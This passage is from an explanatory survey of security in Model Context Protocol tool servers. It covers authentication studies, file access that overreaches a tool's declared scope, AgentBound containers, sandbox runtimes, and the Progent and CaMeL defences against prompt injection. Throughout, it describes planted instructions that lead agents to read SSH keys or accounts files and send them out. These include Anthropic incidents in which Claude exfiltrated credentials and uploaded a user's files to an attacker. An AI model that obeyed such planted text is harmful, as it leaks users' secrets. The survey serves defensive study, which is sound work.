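A third study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a better overall estimate. The researchers found 7,973 live servers using two internet-scanning services. About 41% of these had no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or API key. The researchers kept the servers that required a login, but they also checked a random selection of the open ones. Most of those were tests or demonstrations with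 no sensitive data, but one let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 customer records, including phone numbers and home or business addresses.

### How concentrated the hosting is

If many servers depend on one hosting company, a fault there can affect them all. Sohail found that 65 of the 76 reachable servers (85.5%) had addresses in the network of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Sohail measured the concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds the squares of the providers' shares and equals 1 when a single provider has the whole market. The servers scored 0.736. Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated, a threshold that US antitrust guidelines lowered to 0.18 in December 2023.

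Most of that score comes from the sample, because 56 of the 76 servers share Smithery's one domain. If all 56 are in Cloudflare's network, as seems likely, the other 20 include nine at Cloudflare, three at each of three other networks, and one at each of two more. The index for those 20 servers is 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.05², or 0.275, which is still above both thresholds. But 20 servers are too few to draw much of a conclusion about the whole internet. An address at Cloudflare may also belong to a relay in front of a program that runs elsewhere.

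Smithery's gateway shows the benefits and risks of concentration better than the index does. It gives every server behind it a login check that many developers leave out, but a flaw in the gateway could expose all those servers at once. The gateway also keeps outsiders from inspecting the tools, so when Sohail wanted to scan tool descriptions for planted instructions, he could scan only the seven open servers.

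### What the current rules require

A remote server can avoid caller identity confusion by giving each caller its own credential and checking it on every call. MCP's rules have moved towards this in stages. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first version, from November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. OAuth arrived in March 2025, and in June 2025 the rules began to require servers to check that a token was meant for them. Under the rules of July 2026, the manager's reporting assistant would gain access as follows:

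1. The assistant's application calls the server without a token. The server refuses and states which permission the call needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The application opens a login page for the manager and names the server it wants to use.
3. The manager approves, and the login service issues a token for that server.
4. The application sends the token with every request, and the server must check that the token is valid and meant for it.

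If the assistant later tries to change a document, the server can refuse again and require `files:write`. The website chatbot has no token, so its calls fail even after the manager logs in. If the company wants the chatbot to quote from product brochures, it can issue a separate credential that covers only those. It can cancel that credential without disturbing the assistant, and the server can log which of the two made each call.

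Each token is for one server, so a thief who steals the assistant's token for a calendar server cannot use it to open documents. The rules also forbid a server from passing a caller's token to another service, so the document server needs a separate credential for the cloud storage. However, according to the Model Context Protocol security notes, a token can be tied to one server only if the login service supports this.

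#### What the rules leave open

Both the November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification and the current one make authorisation optional, so a server can follow the protocol without it. This contradicts Sohail's claim that OAuth has been mandatory for hosted servers since June 2025.

Even a server that uses OAuth can mix up its callers, because the token controls who may call the server, not which stored login the server uses. Suppose the chatbot has a valid token for the brochures, but the server uses the manager's storage login for everyone. The chatbot can then get the contract unless the server checks each requested document against the chatbot's permissions. Developers can prevent this by storing each outside login under the verified identity of the user who granted it. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends the same method for the handles that servers issue for baskets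 and workflows.

Huang and colleagues suggest identifying the caller during the opening handshake and tying all later calls to that session. Their sample code compares a stored identifier with a name supplied by the connecting program, and another program could copy that name. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol also removed the handshake and sessions, so each request is now independent. This should discourage developers from checking the caller only once, at the start, although a server can still remember that somebody logged in.

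Long tasks create a different problem. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects agents to keep working long after the user has left and to need more permissions as they go. Under the rules, an application that requests a new permission should also request its old ones again so that it does not lose them. An assistant that needed `files:write` once may therefore keep it for the rest of a long job, which is convenient but works against least privilege. A cautious company could issue a separate, short-lived token for the one task that changes files.

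Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common ones involved dynamic client registration, which lets any program sign itself up with a login service. The July 2026 rules discourage this in favour of identifying an application by a web address where its maker publishes its details. The 119 servers are not typical, because the researchers tested only those that allowed dynamic registration and could not test 316 others that had strict company access controls.

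Even a perfect identity check shows only which application sent a call, not whether a planted instruction prompted it. A reporting assistant whose token is limited to `files:read` could still obey a planted instruction and fetch the wrong document, but it could not change one.

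## A survey of 21,097 servers for file access beyond what their tools declare

When planted text leads an agent to request the wrong file, the harm depends on which files the tool can access. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for tools that can access more than they should. They are a different group from the one that studied caller identity.

The survey calls the problem filesystem capability laundering, because a call that looks harmless, such as a request for a note, can hide access to an unrelated file. The path-prefix flaw in the filesystem server and the unchecked paths in the Git server are examples.

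### When a tool reaches too far

The definition compares what a tool can do to files with what it has good reason to do:

```
A(t)      the arguments to tool t that an attacker can influence
E(t, a)   the reads and writes that happen when t runs with arguments a
Reach(t)  all of E(t, a), taken over every a in A(t)
B(t; d)   the reads and writes that t's declaration and set-up d justify

t oversteps when Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)
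```

The last line means that `Reach(t)` contains at least one read or write outside the tool's boundary, `B(t; d)`. A tool's declaration consists of its name, description and the arguments it accepts. The set-up includes the server's version, its start-up configuration and the folder it is supposed to work in.

Take an invented tool, `read_note`, with the description "Returns one of the user's notes". Its user, Alex, has set it up for a single folder:

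```
read_note(name):
    return contents of "/Users/alex/notes/" + name
```

The boundary covers reading the files in the notes folder and the libraries the program needs to run. But the code does not check the name, so a name containing `..` can lead out of the folder. If planted text can influence the name, `Reach(t)` includes every file Alex's account can read, such as a private SSH key. The key is outside the boundary, so the tool oversteps. A correct path check would shrink `Reach(t)` to the notes folder without changing the tool's declaration.

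A general file reader that Alex has allowed to open any path could return the same key without exceeding its boundary, which is the whole disk. The definition also excludes harm inside the boundary. If Alex keeps a password in a note, planted text could make `read_note` return it, and the tool would still be within its boundary.

A tester can explore `Reach(t)` by running the tool, but has to infer `B(t; d)` from evidence of what somebody intended. Huang, Tang and colleagues give most weight to the start-up configuration, documented folders and path checks in the code. Even a faulty check shows that the developer wanted a limit. A storage folder written into the code is weaker evidence, and a tool's name is weaker still. The name `read_build_log` suggests that a tool should open only logs, but it does not show where the logs are.

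Comparing a tool's description with its code would not reliably find this problem. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make that comparison for 2,214 Python servers. It found a mismatch in 9.93% of the servers' 19,200 tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing a file's permissions or sending data elsewhere. `read_note` might well pass this check, because it is described as returning a note and does so when the name is ordinary. The study also found that 11.3% of the tools had no description at all, which leaves even less evidence of where their boundaries should be.

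### From 21,097 listings to 4,806 servers

The figure of 21,097 is the size of the catalogue that Huang, Tang and colleagues collected from nine registries. They examined far fewer servers closely:

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Listed in the catalogue | 21,097 |
| Open source | 17,919 |
| Local, with usable code | 7,222 |
| Started and classified | 4,806 |
| Code analysis gave a result | 4,292 |
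| Code analysis found a possible flaw | 2,818 |

They left out remote servers, copies of other projects and archived repositories, although people still download some of the archived servers.

The researchers also had to get each server running, which worked for 86.3% of the Python servers and 72.7% of the Node.js servers, but only 23.5% of the Go servers and 11.9% of the Rust servers. As a result, 97% of the remaining servers used Node.js or Python. One registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started. The results therefore describe open-source servers that are easy to run on a laptop, and may not hold for others.

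A language model sorted the 4,806 servers into twelve categories, such as file servers and tools for software development. It also recorded whether each server's tools appeared to make file-related calls, accept paths, read files or write them. It found at least one of these signs in 2,131 servers. Of these, 787 (16.4% of the 4,806) were not in the file-server category.

These 787 servers do not necessarily have a flaw. A memory server has to save an agent's memories somewhere, and a note-taking server has to open notes. The server behind `read_note` would probably be among the 787 both before and after Alex installed a version with a correct path check. The filesystem server would not be among them even in its flawed 2025 version, because it belongs in the file-server category. Huang, Tang and colleagues call the figure a coarse screening signal, and they had no independent labels to measure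 its accuracy. The figure is still useful to a company deciding what to review, because checking only file servers would miss more than a third of the servers that seem to handle files.

The flaws reported in the 2,818 servers in the last row are also unconfirmed. A language model read the code and flagged 10,304 places where a path check seemed to be missing or faulty. Some of these involve web addresses and could not expose a local file. A quarter of the flagged projects produced just over half of the findings.

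### The three-part sandbox test

To find out which suspicions were correct, the researchers ran some of the tools, choosing ones that accepted something like a path and could plausibly return a file's contents. A tool that returns only the number of lines in a file would not qualify, even if it could open any file on the disk.

A language model then drafted a boundary for each tool from the start-up configuration, the path arguments and the description, and the researchers' program widened it to include files that the code needed to run. The program put a fake credential outside the boundary and a harmless file inside it. For `read_note`, the harmless file would be an ordinary note.

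Each tool then went through three runs:

1. The attack runs without a sandbox, and the reply must contain the fake credential.
2. An ordinary request runs inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary. It must succeed, and the sandbox must not block any access.
3. The attack from the first run is repeated inside the sandbox, and the reply must not contain the credential.

The sandbox was nolabs-ai's *nono*, which on a Mac uses the built-in Seatbelt feature to limit which files a process can open.

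Each run rules out a different mistake. If the attack had never worked, its failure in the sandbox would not show that the sandbox stopped it. A sandbox that blocked every file would also stop the attack, but it would make the tool useless, and the ordinary request would fail too.

In the third run, an empty reply counts as a pass even when the operating system reports no blocked access, but the server might have failed for an unrelated reason. This is less likely because the ordinary request succeeded under the same limits.

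### The 150 confirmed cases

The test confirmed 150 cases, each pairing one tool with the boundary the researchers had set for it. In 136 of them, the reply to the unsandboxed attack contained the exact fake credential. Other evidence, such as a file the tool had written or the output of an outside program, confirmed the remaining 14.

A server can have several vulnerable tools, and the paper does not report how many candidates the researchers tested, so dividing 150 by 4,806 would not give the share of servers with a flaw.

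Of the 150 attacks, 144 needed only an ordinary path, and the other six needed a path inside a valid file, such as a Word document or a 3D model. Only 38 attacks had to get past a path check in the code, so the other 112 tools presumably had no check, and their developers would first need to add one. By contrast, about 62% of the findings from the code analysis concerned faulty checks and 36% missing ones.

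The official software kits could make that easier. The Python kit now has `safe_join`, but Huang, Tang and colleagues report that the TypeScript kit, which many Node.js servers use, has nothing similar. They suggest adding a standard path check to it.

Published flaws also suggest that the problem is common. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) covers 24 MCP flaws from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities up to February 2026. Five allowed access outside a permitted folder, making this the second most common type after command injection, which had seven. The collection is small, and it includes the three Git server flaws that Cyata reported, so it is not entirely separate evidence.

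#### The 13 disclosures

Huang, Tang and colleagues reported 13 findings to developers, some of which covered several tools. They prioritized servers where an existing check had failed or the project had publicly promised a narrow scope. Eleven findings were based on evidence in the code or configuration, and the other two on what the tools' declarations implied.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the 13 flaws include two in Anthropic's Git server. It counts those two among the 13 in some places but calls the 13 "additional" in another. It also says that both Git flaws have been fixed, but that fixes or catalogue numbers were still pending for the 13.

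Only one of the Git flaws, which let files from outside the repository be staged, went through all three runs. The researchers identified the other, which let repositories be created in any folder, by reading the code. The official advisory credits a Cyata researcher with reporting that flaw first and one of the paper's authors with writing the patch.

### How far the results support sandboxing

The sandbox stopped all 150 confirmed attacks, but a case was confirmed only if the attack failed inside the sandbox. Any attack that got through would have been left out of the total, so the result doesn't measure the sandbox's success rate. The paper's conclusion that such isolation "reliably enforces" boundaries without disrupting normal use is therefore too strong.

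The test does show that a suitable sandbox can protect a user from a flaw that the developer has not fixed. For each of the 150 tools, the researchers found a set of file permissions that allowed an ordinary request and stopped a working attack. However, they checked only one ordinary request per tool, so the same permissions might block other legitimate uses. For example, a sandbox that lets `read_note` open a text note might make the tool fail when the note includes a picture stored in another folder. All the tests also used one sandbox program on one operating system.

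The boundaries may be wrong, since a language model drafted them and nobody measured their accuracy. The test can flag legitimate access if a boundary is too narrow, or miss a real flaw if it is too wide. The fake credential makes false alarms less likely, because few tools have a good reason to return a credential. The main exception would be a tool meant to open any file the user names.

The researchers also did not systematically test whether tools could create, change or delete files outside their boundaries. In one such trial, a tool wrote a file outside its server's storage folder, and the sandbox blocked the same call. They did not search for harmful combinations of tools either. Their test could therefore miss the attack that used the Git and filesystem servers together, because the filesystem server wrote only where it had permission.

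Finally, every test assumed that the agent would make a harmful tool call, so the results do not show how often planted text would cause an agent to make one.

### A declared file scope for each tool

Huang, Tang and colleagues propose that each tool should declare which files it needs, in a new field called `fs_scope`. The application would receive this field with the rest of the tool list, could check it before approving the tool, and would then enforce it on the server. The proposal does not settle the exact format, but the entry for `read_note` might look like this:

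```json
{
  "name": "read_note",
  "description": "Returns one of the user's notes",
  "fs_scope": {
    "read_only": ["/Users/alex/notes/**"],
    "read_write": []
  }
}
```

A request for Alex's SSH key would then fail even if the server's code had no path check.

Model Context Protocol does not enforce a limit on file access. Roots were only guidance, and the protocol has deprecated them. Tools can carry labels called annotations, such as one that marks a tool as read-only, but these are also only hints. Model Context Protocol (2026) points out in a March post that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The post distinguishes hints from contracts. If a label is useful only when it is true, something should enforce it, such as the program that runs the tool.

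By that standard, `fs_scope` would add little security as a label alone. Enforcement would make a false declaration much less useful to an attacker, because a server could not reach files outside its declared scope and would need approval for a broad one. The main danger would then be users who approve broad requests without reading them. The application would at least have to show the request clearly, but in March 2026 no MCP application displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

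Enforcing a separate scope for each tool is also difficult, because operating systems generally restrict processes, and a server usually runs all its tools in one process. The Linux kernel documentation page *Landlock* describes a typical mechanism, which limits a running thread and anything it later starts. Suppose Alex's server also has a tool that exports notes to the downloads folder. A sandbox around the whole server must allow access to both the notes and downloads folders, so `read_note` could reach the downloads folder too.

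An application could avoid this by starting a separate copy of the server for each tool, with a different sandbox around each copy. nolabs-ai's sandbox already does something similar for command-line programs. For example, it can start Git with access to one repository while the agent that called Git has different permissions. Separate copies would use more memory, though, and could break a server whose tools need to share an open connection or unsaved work.

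A limit for the whole server is simpler. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends that applications run local servers in a sandbox with few permissions and let users grant access to specific folders. jqnatividad (2026), in *Declarative Filesystem Permissions in MCPB Manifest*, asked for a file-access declaration for each desktop extension and rejected declarations for each tool as too complex for users. At the time, installing any extension with file access produced a warning that it could reach everything on the computer, even if it used only folders the user had chosen. The declaration would have made the warning more accurate without restricting the extension.

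The complexity is a good reason not to show users a long list of permissions, but the application could still enforce narrower limits that users don't see. Alex could approve access to the notes and downloads folders once, for the whole server, and the application could keep `read_note` out of the downloads folder.

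## AgentBound: permissions declared per server and enforced from outside

AgentBound also sets its limits for a whole server. Bühler and colleagues presented the system in July 2026 at FSE, a software engineering conference. They propose that each tool server come with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. A separate program would then run the unmodified server in a container that provides only the access the user has approved.

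### What tool servers use, and what they could use

A local server runs as a separate process, but Huang, Tang and colleagues point out that this alone does not limit which files it can open. A weather server therefore has the same access to the user's files as the filesystem server.

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 MCP applications for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 applications (56%), system functions such as those that start other programs in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%). These calls are not evidence of misuse. The search found no file functions in about three quarters of the applications, yet an attacker who took over one of those on a user's machine could still read the user's files.

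In the study by Li and colleagues, file functions appear in 20% of the applications with up to ten GitHub stars and in 62% of those with 1,001 to 10,000. Popular projects may simply contain more code of every kind, but the servers that many people share still seem to be the most likely to handle files. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that less popular servers make more use of dangerous functions, because those with at most ten stars accounted for 1,837 calls, far more than any other group. This seems to be a mistake, since the group totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications in the study, and so evidently count applications rather than calls.

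### A manifest for the filesystem server

The model for AgentBound is Android, where an app's developer lists the permissions the app may use. AgentBound's list has 18 kinds of access, which cover files, environment variables, commands, network connections, devices such as cameras, and the clipboard. A manifest for the filesystem server, adapted from the one by Bühler and colleagues, looks like this:

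```json
{
  "description": "Lets a model read and change files on this computer.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

Here "capabilities" just means kinds of access, not the references Hardy had in mind. The manifest names no folder, because the server's developer can't know where a user keeps their files. The user chooses the folder when the server starts, and decides whether the server may write to it. If Alex wants to confine the server to one project, the result is as follows, in simplified form:

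```
files:    /Users/alex/project, read and write
network:  none
```

If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, such as a network connection, AgentBound stops the run.

The part that enforces these limits is called AgentBox and uses Docker. It connects the approved folder to the container and passes on only the approved environment variables. For a server that needs the internet, it looks up the network addresses of the approved sites and has a firewall block all others. AgentBox doesn't inspect tool calls, so a refusal looks like an ordinary error:

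1. The model calls `read_file` for `/Users/alex/project/plan.md`. The server's path check accepts the path, the file is there, and the server returns it.
2. Planted text leads the model to call `read_file` for a link in the project folder that points to Alex's private SSH key. Suppose the server still has the link flaw from 2025 and accepts the path. It follows the link, but the container has no copy of Alex's key folder, so the server finds no file and returns an error.

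The container blocks the second call, which the server's own check failed to stop. A call to `write_file` would also fail if Alex had made the folder read-only.

The network limit has a gap at the start. AgentBox installs the server's package inside the container before it turns on the firewall, because the installation needs a connection. A malicious package could run its own code during the installation, and that code could probably reach Alex's files, because Docker normally connects folders as soon as a container starts. Installing the package beforehand, in a container without Alex's files, would close the gap.

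### Whether a model can write the manifests

Existing servers have no manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in the PulseMCP directory and could use 296. GPT-5 mini read each server's code and documentation and wrote five draft manifests, which GPT-5 merged into one. The work cost $99.25, which included making a second set of manifests with Android's own permissions for comparison.

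The models listed outgoing network access for 83.1% of the servers, reading environment variables for 79.6%, reading files for 74.1% and writing files for 49.3%. The figure for reading files is about three times the share of servers in which Li and colleagues found file functions. The difference is probably partly because popular servers were chosen and partly because a model can detect a need for files that a search for particular function names would miss.

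The researchers then posted the manifests for 96 of the most popular servers on GitHub and asked the developers to check them. About three quarters never replied. The paper's percentages imply that 17 developers accepted their manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9% appears to be the 17 acceptances out of 21 final verdicts. If the four open discussions count as not accepted, the figure falls to 68%. Even if the developers who replied were typical, 21 verdicts are consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 92%.

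None of the developers said a permission was missing. However, two researchers wrote their own manifests for 48 of the servers. By that standard, the models had left out 23 permissions and added six unnecessary ones. The models' manifests matched the researchers' on 787 of 816 decisions (96.5%), but many of these decisions were easy, since few servers need a camera or a microphone. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely.

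A missing permission is less dangerous than an unnecessary one, because part of the server stops working and somebody will probably notice. An unnecessary permission leaves the server with extra access while everything appears to work. One developer found a permission to read files for a server that only called online services.

### Which attacks the container stopped

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBox on a malicious server of their own and on 14 public examples:

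| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A server tries to steal the user's SSH key | Blocked |
| A maps server and a weather server secretly contact an attacker's address | Both blocked |
| A time server's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server | Not blocked |
| SQL injection in a server for the messaging service WeChat | Not blocked |
| Ten practice servers with various attacks | Six blocked, three not blocked, one partly blocked |

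AgentBox stopped nine of the 14 public attacks, counting the partly blocked server. According to the paper, it prevents every attack that targets system resources and exceeds the permitted access, which is true almost by definition. Whether AgentBox stops an attack depends more on the access the attack needs than on its type. Two of the three prompt injection attacks among the practice servers got through because they affected only the model. AgentBox blocked the third because it needed system resources outside the server's permissions.

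The researchers ran their own malicious server in three set-ups. Without a sandbox, it stole the key. With only the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With its file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key at all. The third set-up is much safer than the second, because a server that can read a key can also return it to the model, and the model can pass it to another server that has network access.

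All these tests assumed a sound policy. The researchers wrote or checked every manifest, and a tester approved the permissions. For the altered maps server, the researchers used a manifest generated from the harmless original. A model generating the manifest from the altered code might have listed the attacker's address as one the server needed, and a hurried user might have approved it.

The container slows servers too little to be a serious drawback. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine, over 1,000 runs of reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching a web address. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer. These times leave out downloading and installing the package, which could take much longer than the start.

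### What planted text can still do inside the permitted folder

A filesystem server has to read and write files, so its manifest has to allow both. If Alex asks for a summary of the project and the model follows a planted instruction to empty every file in it, the server receives ordinary `write_file` calls for a folder it is allowed to write to. AgentBox can't distinguish these from the edits Alex wants. The manifest above omits the separate permission to delete files, but this hardly helps, because overwriting a file with nothing also destroys its contents.

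Alex can still reduce the loss by giving the server less:

| Access given to the filesystem server | What planted text could expose | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Home folder, read and write | All of Alex's files, including login keys | All of them, including start-up files |
| Project folder, read and write | The whole project | The whole project, including its Git settings |
| Project folder read-only, except for `docs` | The whole project | Only `docs` |
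| Project folder, read-only | The whole project | Nothing |

For an agent that documents source code, the third row is about right. Bühler and colleagues suggest that the user grant even less for this task, making the code read-only and allowing writes only to the README file. That probably wouldn't work with the current filesystem server, which edits files through a temporary copy and so needs a small writable folder. Text planted even in that folder could reach another agent.

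Read-only access protects files from damage but doesn't keep them secret. Alex can reduce what might leak by moving passwords and customer data out of the project folder, or by connecting only the subfolder needed for the task. The risk also depends on the other connected servers, because the agent could use one of them to send the data out.

Two incidents in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* show when limits on files and network access help. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the coding agent Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt also asked Claude to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking access to either the credentials folder or the outside address would have prevented the theft, however persuasive the prompt was.

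The second incident involved Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that at the time worked inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A malicious file in the user's working folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's online service. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The upload broke none of the limits, because the files were in the permitted folder and Anthropic's service was on the list of approved sites, since Claude Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

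AgentBox's firewall would have allowed the same upload, because it checks only the address. Approving a site therefore requires as much care as approving a folder, especially if strangers can have accounts on that site. Stopping misuse within the permitted access requires examining individual calls or tracking where data came from.

### Containers and sandboxes without AgentBound

Users can put a server in a container without a manifest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends containers with as few privileges as possible, folders that are read-only unless the server has to write, and firewall rules for outside services. AgentBox uses the same Docker features, so a user who sets them up by hand can get much the same protection for the filesystem server.

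An operating-system sandbox does a similar job without the work of setting up a container, and the server can keep using the programs already on the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced an open-source sandbox runtime that can wrap any program, including a tool server. The runtime uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux, and it sends network traffic through a separate program that checks each destination.

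The two methods differ in what happens when the user forgets something. With a container, a forgotten folder is simply unavailable. Anthropic's runtime restricts writing and network access by default but generally allows reading, so a forgotten folder stays readable. The developer gradion-ai publishes a policy for running the filesystem server this way, with these main settings:

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
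    "denyRead": [".env"],
    "allowWrite": [".", "~/.npm"]
  },
  "network": {
    "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
  }
}
```

The policy blocks `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and allows writing in the current folder. It doesn't block the user's SSH keys, so only the server's own path check still keeps it from reading them. A stricter policy would block the whole home folder and then allow the project, as Anthropic suggests for shell commands in Claude Code.

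The other two exceptions are there because `npx` downloads the server and stores it in `~/.npm`. That folder also holds programs that `npx` may run again, perhaps outside the sandbox, so a compromised server could tamper with them. Installing the server in advance should make both exceptions unnecessary. gradion-ai does this for a web-fetching server, which can then connect only to `example.com`.

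Sandboxes have flaws too. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, early versions of the runtime didn't properly enforce the network limit if the policy listed no allowed sites. A user who wanted to block all connections could have blocked none. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. AgentBound also depends on its sandbox, which uses Docker and the Linux kernel, and Bühler and colleagues suggest further operating-system restrictions in case Docker fails.

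#### Sandboxed agents with unsandboxed servers

An application's sandbox may not cover its tool servers. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's own file tools follow separate permission rules, and local tool servers, such as the filesystem server, run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on.

Anthropic describes how to run all of Claude Code, including the servers, inside the runtime or a container. Claude Code and the servers then share one policy, which has to allow everything that any of them needs. That includes writing to Claude Code's own configuration files, so a compromised server could change them. A separate sandbox around each server is safer but takes more work.

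Anthropic has also moved the local servers in Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine. Administrators now decide which local servers to allow, as they would with any other software. Inside the virtual machine, the servers were hard to audit and could break when the machine was updated, and some needed programs on the user's computer, such as databases. These problems would make it difficult to sandbox every server by default.

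Other developers have begun to reuse these tools. Pkg Stats' *@vscode/sandbox-runtime* lists a version of Anthropic's runtime for Visual Studio Code but doesn't show whether the editor applies it to tool servers. Ecosyste.ms lists a public implementation of AgentBound whose developer calls it experimental and not ready for production use.

### Who writes each policy and keeps it current

AgentBound splits the work of writing a policy between the server's developer, who lists the kinds of access the server needs in a manifest, and the user, who chooses the folders and sites. If a new release needs another kind of access, it won't work fully until the developer updates the manifest. With a container or the sandbox runtime, the user or a company's administrator has to write the whole policy and find out what to change when an update breaks something.

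Developers know their own code best, but they have a reason to request more permissions than they need, since a server with broad permissions produces fewer complaints. It is also unclear how many would maintain a manifest. Most didn't reply to the researchers, although they may just have ignored an automated message.

Users know which files matter, but they may not study each request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. AgentBound has an advantage here because it prompts users about folders when a server starts rather than at every call. But if the folder changes with each task, users have to approve it each time and may become just as careless.

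In a company, an administrator can write one policy for each server, test it with a pinned version of that server, and distribute both to everyone. People at home have to do this themselves or rely on the host application's defaults, which often include no sandbox for local servers. The makers of host applications could help home users most by having the application start each new server in a container and ask the user to choose one folder to share with it, read-only by default.

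For the filesystem server, a manifest adds little to such a container. Users already know that the server reads and writes files, and only they can decide which folder it should have access to. Manifests are more useful for unfamiliar servers. If a weather server's manifest lists permission to read files, the user has a good reason to refuse before the server runs.

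## Rules on individual tool calls and on where data may flow

A container can confine the filesystem server to one folder, but it doesn't determine which files in the folder a task needs or track where their contents go afterwards. Two research designs from 2025 are meant to control file access and data flow. Progent checks every tool call against rules for the user's current task. CaMeL fixes the sequence of calls before any model reads outside text, then tracks where each piece of data came from.

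Suppose Alex downloads a supplier's quote and asks an agent to read it and email the supplier a short reply confirming the delivery date. The supplier has hidden a line in the quote telling the agent to open Alex's accounts file and copy its contents into the reply. The filesystem server is allowed to read both files, and the agent has to email the supplier, so neither a path check nor a firewall would stop the theft.

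### Progent checks each call

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Progent*, sits between the agent and its tools. Before the agent starts, a language model reads Alex's request and the list of tools, then writes a policy. For this task it might be:

```
allow read_file   if path is "/Users/alex/Downloads/quote.txt"
allow send_email  if to is "sales@supplier.example"
block everything else
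```

Ordinary code then compares each call with the policy:

1. The agent calls `read_file` for the quote, which the policy allows.
2. The agent follows the planted line and calls `read_file` for the accounts. No rule allows that path, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error that reminds the agent of Alex's task.
3. The agent sends the reply without the accounts.

To write these rules, the model needs to know the file and the address in advance. If the address appears only in the quote, the policy has to change after the agent has read it. Progent lets a model propose such changes, but by then the model may have read an attacker's text. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, therefore compares the two policies:

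```
A(P)    every tool call that the current policy P allows
A(P')   every tool call that the proposed policy P' allows

if A(P') ⊆ A(P): apply P'
otherwise: ask for approval
```

A proposal that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that would allow any new call, such as reading the accounts, needs approval from Alex or from an automatic setting. Planted text can influence the proposal, but it can't widen the policy without that approval.

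Progent is less effective if Alex asks the agent to check the quote against the accounts before replying. The policy must then let the agent read both files, and the email rule checks only the address, so the agent could paste the accounts into the reply. Progent can also test the body of an email against a text pattern, but a pattern is unlikely to match accounts that a model has paraphrased.

### CaMeL makes the plan first

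CaMeL comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. Willison welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after two and a half years with little progress towards a robust solution to prompt injection.

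As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which for Alex's original request might be:

```
quote = read_file("/Users/alex/Downloads/quote.txt")
reply = reading_model("Confirm the delivery date briefly", quote)
send_email("sales@supplier.example", reply)
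```

A separate model with no tools reads the quote. The planted line may mislead this model, but the model cannot open the accounts, and no step in the program opens them. The plan therefore rules out the theft before the agent opens the quote. The supplier could still affect the wording of the reply, for instance by making it confirm the wrong date.

If Alex wants the quote checked against the accounts, the program has to open both files and pass them to the reading model. The planted line could then make that model copy the accounts into the reply. CaMeL handles this by labelling every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The reply depends on the accounts, so it carries their restrictions too. Before sending it, CaMeL runs a policy such as this:

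```
on send_email(to, body):
    if the person at "to" may not read body: refuse
```

If the label on the accounts lists only Alex as a reader, CaMeL blocks the reply. Someone has to supply that label in advance, because an ordinary file doesn't list who may receive its contents by email. CaMeL would also block a harmless reply saying that the quote is too high, because that reply depends on the accounts too.

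### Attack success and completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office accounts. Its attacks are instructions planted in the text that tools return.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents another system for checking tool calls, reports that agents using Progent completed 76.3% of tasks, about three percentage points less than without it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%.

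In these tests, Progent automatically accepted every proposed change to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The low attack rates therefore show mainly that GPT-4o wrote good policies. On AgentDojo, its initial policies alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every change that widened it, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes widened the policy, so this reviewer would have had far fewer decisions to make than someone who approves every call.

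Later studies have compared Progent and CaMeL on the same tasks. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a rival system of that name, reports these averages for one of its three agent models:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed during attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
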